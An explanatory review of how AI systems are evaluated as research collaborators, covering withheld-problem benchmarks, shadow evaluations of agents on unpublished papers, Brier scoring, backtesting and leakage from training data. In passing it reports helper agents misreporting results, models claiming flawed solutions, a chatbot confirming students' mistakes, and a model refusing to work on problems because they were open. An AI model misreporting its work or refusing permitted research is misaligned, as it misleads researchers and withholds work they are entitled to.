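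First Proof reports average scores, so a proof that one referee scored 1 and another 0 counts as correct, just like one that both scored 0.5. The organizers also publish the referees' reports, so readers can look for such disagreements.

Each batch works as a clean test only once, because later models can learn the published solutions. Grading is also hard to repeat. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system, Ansatz, on the second batch in September without web access, and counted all ten problems as passed, including one with a partial solution. AI graders compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and referee summaries. This is a much weaker check than refereeing the proofs, particularly when the question already contains the conclusion, so Ansatz's score of ten is not comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

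### Shadow evaluations

In First Proof, an AI tries to prove statements that somebody else has formulated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished work to test AI on a whole research project. In this test, called a shadow evaluation, an AI works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what it produces.

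They took two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. They posed each paper's research question without hinting at a promising approach. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an agent program called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model credits, graphics processors for experiments and full web access.

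The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the tables paper 1 ("strong reject"). They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow and impenetrable writing. They were more impressed by the literature reviews, and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical error themselves, although before seeing any results, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors.

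Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what went wrong, and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and then drew broad conclusions.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the authors did, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
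- They did not go back and start again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining time arguing that no detector of the kind it sought could work.
- They managed time and money badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- They lost track of instructions. Both exceeded the page limit, and the personas agent settled on a method after five hours although it had planned 42 hours of exploration.

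The final papers were at least honest. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case, as its instructions required. In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, most papers failed on integrity.

To test whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues reran the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent found real data for its tests, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also spent all its credits in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. The failures are therefore not specific to one model or program, although a better-designed setup might avoid some of them.

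The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, and a member of its core team had coauthored the tables paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and acknowledge that this could have biased the evaluation's design and their reading of the logs. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into an early idea.

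The two rejections are fairly convincing because the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, made many of the same criticisms. But the agents' self-review never recommended accepting a draft, so it may also reject good papers. One of the outside AI reviewers, by contrast, was lenient enough to recommend accepting early drafts. The explanation for the agents' failure is less certain than the failure itself. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Both models tested so far are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

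### From withheld problems to open ones

A model that solves most of the withheld problems it is given may still solve few open ones. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten withheld problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that it solved only 2 of 68 open Erdős problems. The two results are not entirely comparable, because Adamczewski and Bloom chose important problems and required proofs in Lean. But OpenAI's unreleased model did not always have to produce a Lean proof, and it also obtained results on only about 9% of the open problems that Leech and colleagues report it was given.

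One reason for the gap is that each withheld problem already has at least a partial solution, so the AI is never asked to do something impossible. The wording can also help, as in the four of ten problems in the second batch that stated what was to be proved. On two of the yes-or-no questions, Momus spent its attempt trying to prove the wrong answer, a risk researchers face with any open conjecture.

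Withheld solutions are also short. The limits of 5, 8 and 12 pages would all have excluded OpenAI's 18-page proof on the unit distance conjecture. Short does not mean easy, though, and the time people needed is a poor guide to what AI can solve:

| Problem in the second batch | Contributors' time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
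| Metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Screening, by contrast, makes withheld problems harder than a typical research question. Before First Proof's second batch, contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the ten that the organizers used. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 lemmas and can settle 60 with a quick query to a model. If a stronger system solves those 60 and half of the rest, it handles 80% of the lemmas, but it would score only 50% on a test drawn from the other 40. First Proof scores could therefore understate how much an AI helps with everyday work while overstating its chances on a famous conjecture.

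The AI also receives problems that are already well posed. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the topology problem, said that the novelty was in defining the object, and that its properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood it. All four systems solved the problem, but none had to invent the definition. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to make more of these choices themselves and did much worse, although the field, models and grading also differed.

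Finally, an unpublished solution may resemble a published one, as Schwartz's did. Specialists have usually already tried adapting the nearest published proof to a well-known open problem. An AI that is good at such adaptations will therefore do better on fresh lemmas than on open problems where adaptation has failed.

Withheld problems are not necessarily an easier kind of problem than open ones. Problem 7 of the first batch had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia solved it, though with far more computing than it had needed before. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists further AI results on open problems, including OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI can clearly solve open problems, but how often it will solve a particular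 kind remains uncertain.

Evaluators could measure this by asking each contributor for one solved and one unsolved problem from the same project and running the same systems on both. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures drawn at random, which avoids the bias of choosing them by hand. Until there are more such comparisons, the kinds of mistake that referees find are probably a better guide to performance on open problems than the scores. An AI that invents a theorem on a solved problem will probably do the same on an open one, where the researcher will find it harder to notice.

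### Adding a human collaborator

First Proof bans human help, and the people running the shadow evaluations stepped in only to fix a fault, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Neither method can therefore measure uplift or synergy as it stands, but the referees' reports show where a collaborator might have made a difference.

ProofCouncil did much of the work on the coin-flip problem by reducing it to a criterion that is essentially a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. However, it did not identify the conjecture. A specialist who recognized it could have applied a published partial result and obtained the contributors' own theorem.

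A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 10, which is about operator algebras. The problem's contributor had expected a strong graduate student to take two or three weeks to prove the result from scratch. These estimates are for people with different levels of expertise, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much time the AI's draft would save. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning similar researchers to repair the draft or start from scratch.

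A fuller version would be a crossover trial on withheld problems, with mathematicians who know the field but not the solutions. Running the AI alone on the same problems would reveal any synergy. Contributors already write down their proof strategy before the test, and could turn it into a list of milestones. For the coin-flip problem, the milestones might be finding the reduction, recognizing the conjecture and applying the partial result. If a researcher alone reached one milestone, the AI alone also reached one, and the two together reached all three, uplift and synergy would both be two milestones.

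Graders would still need to be free to credit arguments that differ from the contributors', since AI solutions to three problems in the second batch used such arguments. They should also see the work in a standard form that does not reveal who had the AI. The session records would help explain any difference between people who had the AI and those who did not. First Proof asked for complete transcripts in an informal public experiment launched in June, though it did not verify them.

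In a shadow evaluation, a researcher who had not seen the paper could spend an hour a day with the agent. The AI reviewers in the original runs raised many of the right objections but buried them among minor ones, so the researcher might only need to say which mattered. The paper's authors could then compare the result with what an agent and a researcher each produce alone.

Secrecy would be harder to maintain than in First Proof. Dozens of participants would see each batch of problems and type them into commercial models, so the organizers would need providers that do not retain the data. Contributors would also have to hold back their papers until after the last session, and in a fast-moving field someone else might publish the solution first.

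## Grading a session after its problem is solved

Evaluators can grade an AI immediately against a withheld solution, but only on problems that somebody has already solved. When a researcher and an AI work on an open problem, the answer may arrive months or years later. Retrospective grading means keeping the session record and scoring it after someone solves the problem.

Evaluators first store the session record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. They can publish a digest of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. Next they list the AI's claims and recommendations that a solution could settle, along with the probability the AI gave each one. The researcher has to ask for these probabilities during the session, because a grader cannot score a word like "promising". Recommendations also need rewording as claims that can be true or false, so "try induction"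 becomes "induction will prove this lemma".

Someone should list the session's claims while the problem is still open, because people who know the solution tend to read hints of it into the session. The evaluators also set the scoring rule in advance, including how to score claims that the solution leaves undecided and how long to wait for a solution. Once experts accept a solution, graders who understand it mark each claim as right, wrong or undecided.

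### Scoring the AI's confidence

The Brier score penalizes a confident mistake more than a tentative one, which a count of correct claims would not do. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proved right and 0 if it proved wrong, so lower scores are better. In the invented session below, a researcher and an AI discuss a conjecture about networks. Somebody later shows that it is false and that the smallest counterexample has 50 points.

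| The AI's claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conjecture holds for networks without loops | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| The same proof works for all networks | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |
| The conjecture fails for some network | 0.3 | Right | 0.49 |
| It fails for a network with fewer than 20 points | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.01 |

The average is 0.87 / 4, or 0.218, which is slightly better than the 0.25 the AI would have scored by always saying 0.5.

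Squaring the gap gives the lowest, and so best, average score to an AI that states honest probabilities. If 70% of its claims of a certain kind are right, stating a probability of 0.7 for each gives an average score of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. The comparison with 0.25 is fair only when about half of the claims prove right, as they did here. If only one suggestion in ten works, an AI can score 0.09 by stating 0.1 every time, and a score of 0.218 would be poor.

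Four claims are far too few to judge an AI. If the claim at 0.3 had turned out to be false, the average would have fallen to 0.118. The two large penalties also come from a single misjudgment, because if the conjecture fails for one network, no proof can work for all networks. Evaluators therefore learn more from many sessions on different problems than from many claims in one session.

An AI can rank its ideas well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 74% and 75% of the time, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than 0.25,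 the score for always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Evaluators should therefore report both the AI's Brier score and how well it ranked its suggestions, since a researcher deciding what to try first mostly needs the ranking.

Poor calibration is also fairly easy to fix. Igoe and colleagues trained an open-weight model on hypotheses with known outcomes, and its best version scored 0.177. Rescaling a model's probabilities to fit known outcomes improved calibration nearly as much, though it cannot improve the model's ranking of hypotheses. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training models to predict which research idea would do better improved their scores from about 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.21. Graded sessions could supply the known outcomes for training or rescaling.

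Asking the researcher for probabilities is also worthwhile. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models correctly predicted the results of 14% to 26% of experiments and experts about 20%, but the experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered predictable and 5% of those they considered unpredictable. If a researcher states a probability before and after hearing the AI's advice, the change in their Brier score measures how much the AI improved their judgment.

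### Historical backtesting

Evaluators can avoid the wait with historical backtesting, in which they give a system only literature from before a cutoff date and grade its output against what researchers published afterward. Investors test trading strategies on past prices in the same way.

Hui Mao, an independent researcher, published two such studies in August 2026, both on questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* started from 2,512 papers published between 2015 and 2020. Its system extracted claims and looked for pairs that seemed to conflict. A human reviewer checked 16 of the top-ranked pairs and found only one real contradiction, though some of the other pairs also suggested questions. An AI judge then compared the final ten questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026 and classified two as answered, seven as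 partly addressed and one as independently posed but still open.

One of the answered questions was about the planet HD 209458 b. A 2017 analysis had found surprisingly little water in its atmosphere, and the question was whether this was real or an artifact of the method. By 2025, three independent analyses had found a normal amount of water.

Later researchers had taken up all ten questions, but the study had no comparison group to show how unusual that was. Mao also acknowledged two reasons to expect a high figure. Astronomers already studied the planets in these questions intensively, and some of the later papers were found through literature searches on those planets.

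Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) added the missing comparisons and used a larger collection of later papers. "Premise refuted" means later work overturned the published claim behind the question, as with the claim about water on HD 209458 b.

| Source of the questions | Questions | Taken up | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
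| Random published claims, in a fixed template | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, asked for valuable open questions | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Open questions listed in review papers | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| Most-cited papers, in a fixed template | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicting abstracts, in a fixed template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting abstracts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

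Researchers took up 73% of the questions about randomly chosen claims, so the original ten out of ten was weak evidence. That score also fell to eight when the judge saw the larger collection of later papers. GPT-4.1 working alone had the highest share of questions taken up because it asked broad questions that many papers touch on. Only 5% of its questions named a specific planet or similar object, while at least 95% of those built from conflicting abstracts did. The share answered is more informative, and GPT-4.1 did much better when it only had to word a conflict that a simple program had found.

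The labels are unreliable. Two human annotators who classified 90 questions agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. When Mao gave the judge papers retrieved for a different question, it still classified 20% of the questions as taken up. The 39% figure therefore means little by itself. The gap between 39% and 15% is more credible because three judges ranked those two methods in the same order. However, all three judges were OpenAI models.

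In *BioDisco*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) tested a system of AI agents that proposes biomedical hypotheses. They gave it the background to 134 findings published in August 2023 and let it search only papers from before the end of 2022. Its hypotheses had a median score of 0.68 for similarity in meaning to the real findings, while unrelated findings scored 0.34 against one another. The comparison is weak because any hypothesis written from the same background will share the real finding's topic, and one that predicted the opposite effect might score nearly as well.

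In a second test, Ke and colleagues asked BioDisco about 300 pairs, such as a gene and a disease, and checked whether its hypothesis implied the same relationship, positive or negative, that researchers later reported. It was right for 82% to 90% of pairs, depending on the type of pair, compared with about 50% for guessing. But every pair had a relationship, so the test could not show whether BioDisco proposes links that do not exist.

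ForeSCITE extrapolates from the direction a field has been moving. In *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026) converted the conclusions of about three million papers into lists of numbers that place similar conclusions close together. They sorted the conclusions into 407 topics, estimated how each topic had shifted over time, and moved existing conclusions further in their topic's direction. A language model then turned the new positions back into sentences.

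Chang and colleagues graded the results by looking for pairs of biomedical terms that appeared together in a hypothesis and in later papers, but never in earlier ones. At best, about 2% of ForeSCITE's pairs met this test. Random new pairs met it 0.00095% of the time, or 0.689% if the sampling favored terms that already had many connections. ForeSCITE therefore did about 2,000 times better than the first baseline and about three times better than the second. The second comparison is fairer because well-studied genes and diseases keep appearing in new combinations. The test can miss correct pairs among the other 98%, since researchers could test only a small share of them in the two and a half years of later literature. It can also count incorrect pairs as successes, because a paper can mention a drug and a disease together to report that the drug failed.

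### When training data includes the future

Restricting what a system can look up does not remove what its model learned in training. GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, so it covers more than three years of the literature that Mao used to grade questions from a 2020 cutoff.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. A model with no such memory might give a probability of 0.4 to an event that later happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If the memory moves its forecast halfway to 1, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. Moving halfway to the outcome thus brings three quarters of the possible improvement. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derived this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and concluded that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes that were widely covered. The disproof of a famous conjecture would be a typical case.

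Evaluators usually look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before the end of its training than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can mislead in both directions. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after the models' training ended, and four still did better on the older questions, probably because models know more about the period just before their training ends. They also proved that equal scores on events before and after the end of training do not rule out leakage. A sound test needs further evidence, such as a sudden jump in errors exactly at the end of training or a comparison with a similar model whose training ended earlier.

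*TEMPO* (Zhang, 2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned after the cutoff does not work reliably. Training models to use only evidence from before the cutoff reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

Mao tried to measure the problem by repeating the test with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. Only the papers published after the 2024 cutoff postdate GPT-4.1's training. Researchers answered 16.0% of GPT-4.1's questions from that period and 14.7% of its earlier ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because Zhang and Stadie criticize this kind of comparison and the last period had just 50 questions. The template questions built from conflicting abstracts are better evidence, because no language model helped write them and researchers still answered 25% of them in the main test.

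Ke and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the August 2023 findings. Its training had ended in September 2021, which gives strong protection against the model having already seen the findings, but few researchers would now choose that model. Chang and colleagues set ForeSCITE's cutoff at March 31, 2023, when the training data of its underlying language model ended. The system in Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) could look up only papers from June 2023 or earlier, but its model's training data ran to December. Jiang wrongly calls those six months a safety margin, when they gave the model a chance to learn from some of the papers used to grade its ideas.

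A stored session avoids this difficulty if the research problem was still unsolved when the session took place. Mao has prepared a test with the same advantage by freezing 200 questions on August 17, 2026. Graders will compare them with papers published from 2027 to 2030, so the first results cannot arrive before 2031.

### Hindsight

Once people know a solution, the path to it looks obvious, so graders may decide that a vague remark anticipated the key idea, or blame an AI for missing something that no expert saw at the time. Erdős's unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs among N points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians who looked at it assumed it was true and tried to prove it, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it. An AI that had given the conjecture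 a 90% chance in 2025 would have shared the experts' view, but its Brier score for that claim would be 0.81. Graders might have given poor ratings in 2025 to an AI that urged a search for counterexamples, and might give the same session excellent ratings now.

Hindsight has little effect on how graders judge whether a claim is true, so grading a list of claims made in advance protects well against it. Counting a failed 90% forecast as a miss is also fair if the AI's other 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten. Hindsight can bias graders more when they judge whether an idea was sensible. To measure that effect, evaluators could have one group of experts rate the record before the solution appears and a similar group rate it afterward, then compare the ratings.

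Hindsight can also enter before grading starts. The question from Mao's system originally assumed that the low water measurement on HD 209458 b was correct. A human editor who knew the later literature reworded it to ask whether the measurement was an artifact. Mao acknowledges that without this edit the question could not have counted as a successful challenge to the measurement. The later literature may not have influenced the edit, but a backtest cannot show whether it did.

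Chang and colleagues' examples have a similar weakness. ForeSCITE produced 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells. GPT-5 selected 240 of them for two biologists, who judged 37 both novel and plausible. The paper describes five hypotheses in detail, and later studies supported some of them. One was to use a certain kind of CAR-T cell against synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and in June 2026 another team reported success in mice. But two of the five were not among the 37, and Chang and colleagues chose and assessed all five with the later literature at hand. They acknowledge that such examples cannot establish a success rate.

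### Sessions that never get a grade

Graders can score a session fully only if somebody solves its problem, and the problems that people solve first are probably the easier ones. For example, 20 of 100 stored sessions might be on problems that someone solves within two years. If the AI's main suggestion was sound in 60% of those 20 sessions and 20% of the other 80, graders would report a success rate of 60%, when the rate across all 100 was 28%.

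Evaluators can limit the bias from grading only solved problems by registering every session at the start and reporting how many still have no grade. They can also grade the parts that are settled early, since someone may prove or refute a lemma long before anyone solves the whole problem. If two AIs worked on the same problems, evaluators can compare them fairly on the solved ones, although the AI that did better on those might not do better on the rest.

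### Good ideas off the successful route

A problem can have several solutions, and the first one published might not use the AI's idea. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which models read the earlier work behind a published paper and each proposed ten ideas. Another model checked whether any idea matched the paper, but an idea that failed this check could still have been a good research direction. Ke and colleagues say that a hypothesis can be valuable even if experiments later disprove it. Jiang's scoring gives zero to an idea that matches no later paper, which could penalize the most original ideas.

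Graders should ask whether a suggestion was correct, and record separately whether the published solution used it. They could give an unused suggestion to a current AI and ask it to look for a proof based on the suggestion. If the AI finds a proof and a proof assistant accepts it, the suggestion was correct. Otherwise, graders still don't know whether it was correct.

A grader can also be too generous, because a vague suggestion fits almost any solution. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), the model whose forecasts matched more later papers also made broader forecasts. Requiring each suggestion to name a method and what the method will achieve would exclude most of these easy matches.

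### Sessions that influence the solution

If a researcher follows the AI's advice and solves the problem, the advice will look right partly because the researcher tried it. An equally good idea that the AI rated at 0.1 may never be tried, so graders can't tell whether the low rating was fair. To check, researchers could pick a few low-rated suggestions at random and spend a day on each.

Evaluators should not discard sessions that influenced the solution, because such influence is the help they hope to find. They can ask the solvers what they had read and grade sessions connected to the solution separately from the others. A lemma is true or false regardless of who proved it, but a prediction such as "this approach will succeed first" can come true because the AI made it.

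### How long the wait is now

Researchers may have stopped using a model by the time its grade arrives, though this objection is now somewhat weaker in mathematics. vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?* reports that Thomas Bloom included the unit distance problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems on April 16, 2026, partly to show that some Erdős problems were truly hard. OpenAI announced a disproof less than five weeks later, on May 20. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July, after people had failed to do so for more than 50 years. OpenAI's 372 results followed in October. By the end of that month, anyone who had stored sessions on the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* could have graded the sessions on a quarter of those conjectures.

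As problems get solved faster, selection bias worsens in one respect, because the graded problems will mostly be ones that AI can solve. Many of AI's best-known mathematical successes are on Erdős problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how mathematicians are trying to work out what makes these problems different from the rest of mathematics. Graders may also have to wait for experts to identify which ideas in a computer-checked proof mattered, for example with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

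The wait is still long in the experimental sciences. Jiang allowed 30 months for later papers to appear, and Mao recommends at least four years. Researchers could not address one of Mao's questions, about carbon dioxide on the TRAPPIST-1 planets, until the James Webb Space Telescope had collected data, and light from the star's uneven surface has so far prevented a clear answer.

Grades for an obsolete model are still useful for checking the people and AI judges who rated its sessions at the time. Evaluators can also run an old model again after a problem is solved, if its training ended before the solution appeared and it has no web access. After OpenAI's successes, for example, such reruns could help show which earlier versions of ChatGPT could have solved the same problems with the right prompting. Nobody knows this, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*.

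No published study appears to have regraded stored research sessions after someone solved their problems, so the evidence for the method comes from backtests and forecasts. Suitable records exist, however. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) includes the prompts and replies from work on a machine learning question that had been open for more than a decade. In the first attempts, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the most sophisticated arguments, Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with obvious flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused because it recognized the problem as open. Graders who know the eventual counterexample could check whether any failed attempt came close to it. They would also need a rule for refusals, which contain no claims to score but still take up the researcher's time.

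*OpenProblemBench* could provide a larger test. Between 13 and 16 of its problems had at least one submission that counted as a solution, depending on which of Li and colleagues' judges did the marking. Once someone publishes an accepted solution to a problem, experts could reread the submissions on it and find out which judges were right.

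## Whether high ratings predict good research

Judges can agree with one another and all be wrong, so evaluators have to check ratings against results as well as against other ratings. TASTE cannot reveal this kind of error because its answer key consists of researchers' preferences.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed five researchers with relevant backgrounds 45 pairs of ideas from published papers about language models and asked which idea in each pair had done better in experiments. A researcher's choice matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. The agreement figure is inflated because each researcher's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The pairs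 were hard, and with only 45 of them the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, so researchers may do better on ordinary choices.

Evaluators who use process ratings as a stand-in for results assume that good collaboration makes good results more likely, that experts can recognize good collaboration while it is happening, and that fluency, confidence and flattery do not sway the experts' ratings. If any of these assumptions is false, the ratings might not predict results.

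### Whether better collaboration brings better results

Meier and colleagues found no substantial correlation between their process ratings and the students' diagnoses. An experiment can test the link more directly, by changing how an AI collaborates and measuring the results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine learning programs, each with four planted errors. One chatbot confirmed the students' mistaken beliefs and the other corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students recovered 49% of the performance lost to the errors, compared with 5% with the agreeable one. They spent about 47% of their time relying on bad advice with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

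Correcting a partner's mistakes therefore seems to improve results, at least for beginners. But a separate AI model with access to the solutions identified the student's wrong beliefs for both chatbots, and nobody could give them that help on an open problem. An AI that challenges a researcher's idea about an unproved lemma may be mistaken itself, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

The researchers who labeled the recordings agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.71, but they too knew which advice was correct. Experts who rate work on an open problem have to recognize promising work without that knowledge. The best evidence on whether they can comes from ratings of ideas and papers, since nobody seems to have compared ratings of research sessions with later results.

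### The same ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. An AI model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them.

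In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The gap between the overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, was too small to show a real difference. Most of the human writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so the AI's ideas were not being compared with their best work. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

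In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to researchers who had not proposed them, to find out which ideas worked. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one, after about 100 hours of work each. Then 58 reviewers scored the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

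| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower on every measure afterward. With so few ideas, the human lead at the end could be chance, but the larger fall in the AI's scores probably isn't. These 24 AI ideas may have been overrated by chance at first, since their overall score started at 5.38, compared with 4.83 for all the AI's ideas in the first study. That would account for only about 0.55 of the 1.98 points they lost.

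Group averages do not show whether higher-rated ideas from the same source turn out better than lower-rated ones. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. AI ideas that reviewers rated more exciting before tended to be rated less exciting afterward (a correlation of −0.32). Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4, and noisy scores weaken any correlation. If half of the variation in scores at each stage were error, even a perfect link between promise and result would appear as a correlation of 0.5. The overall correlation for the AI ideas would be too low to fit a perfect link, but a moderate one remains possible.

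Reviewers of the proposals often said they expected the method to work. They also gave credit for plans that nobody carried out. One AI proposal excited them partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Researchers replaced the planned human evaluation in six AI ideas, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded those six. Once reviewers saw results, they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked in the proposals.

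No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still relies on these two studies and treats how to use results to improve later ideas as an open problem. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones and found a larger gap in idea quality (2.23 standard deviations) than in execution (0.90). This is consistent with AI ideas being disappointing, but it does not test whether early ratings predict later ones.

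AI agents could make a replication cheaper by carrying out the ideas, but the outcome would depend on the agent. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that on one model-training task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 would have blamed many ideas for GPT-5's failure to implement them.

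### Review scores and citations

Review scores had almost no correlation with later citations for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, even though reviewers could see the finished results. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for that year's submissions seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a log scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones.

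Part of this contrast is a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables hardly varies. If scores and citations were normally distributed and correlated at 0.3 across all submissions, the correlation would be about 0.22 in the bottom three quarters and 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is lower still, so reviewers probably were worse at predicting citations among the top papers, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

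Two other scores better predicted how often accepted papers were cited. Citations correlated at 0.16 with reviewers' guesses about which papers would have a major impact, and at 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

Citations are a weak measure of quality because they do not reflect use in industry or influence on public policy, and because researchers also cite papers to criticize them. Acceptance at a famous conference probably also raises a paper's citations, so the reviewers may have partly caused the outcome they were supposed to predict. The conference also asked reviewers to score quality separately from impact. The low correlation therefore suggests that ratings and influence are different things more strongly than it suggests that the ratings were wrong.

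### Plausible claims from an AI scientist

A statistical test can sometimes settle a claim that an expert could only call plausible. KOSMOS is an AI system that searches the literature, analyzes data and proposes explanations. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses it generated about radiation. They compared each hypothesis with a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. To test a hypothesis that five genes predict how cells respond to radiation, for example, they would draw 10,000 random sets of five genes and count how many predicted the response at least as well. The table has four rows because one hypothesis named two genes.

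| KOSMOS's claim | Measured result | Random genes that did as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of the p53 system, which reacts to damaged DNA | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns certain genes down | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
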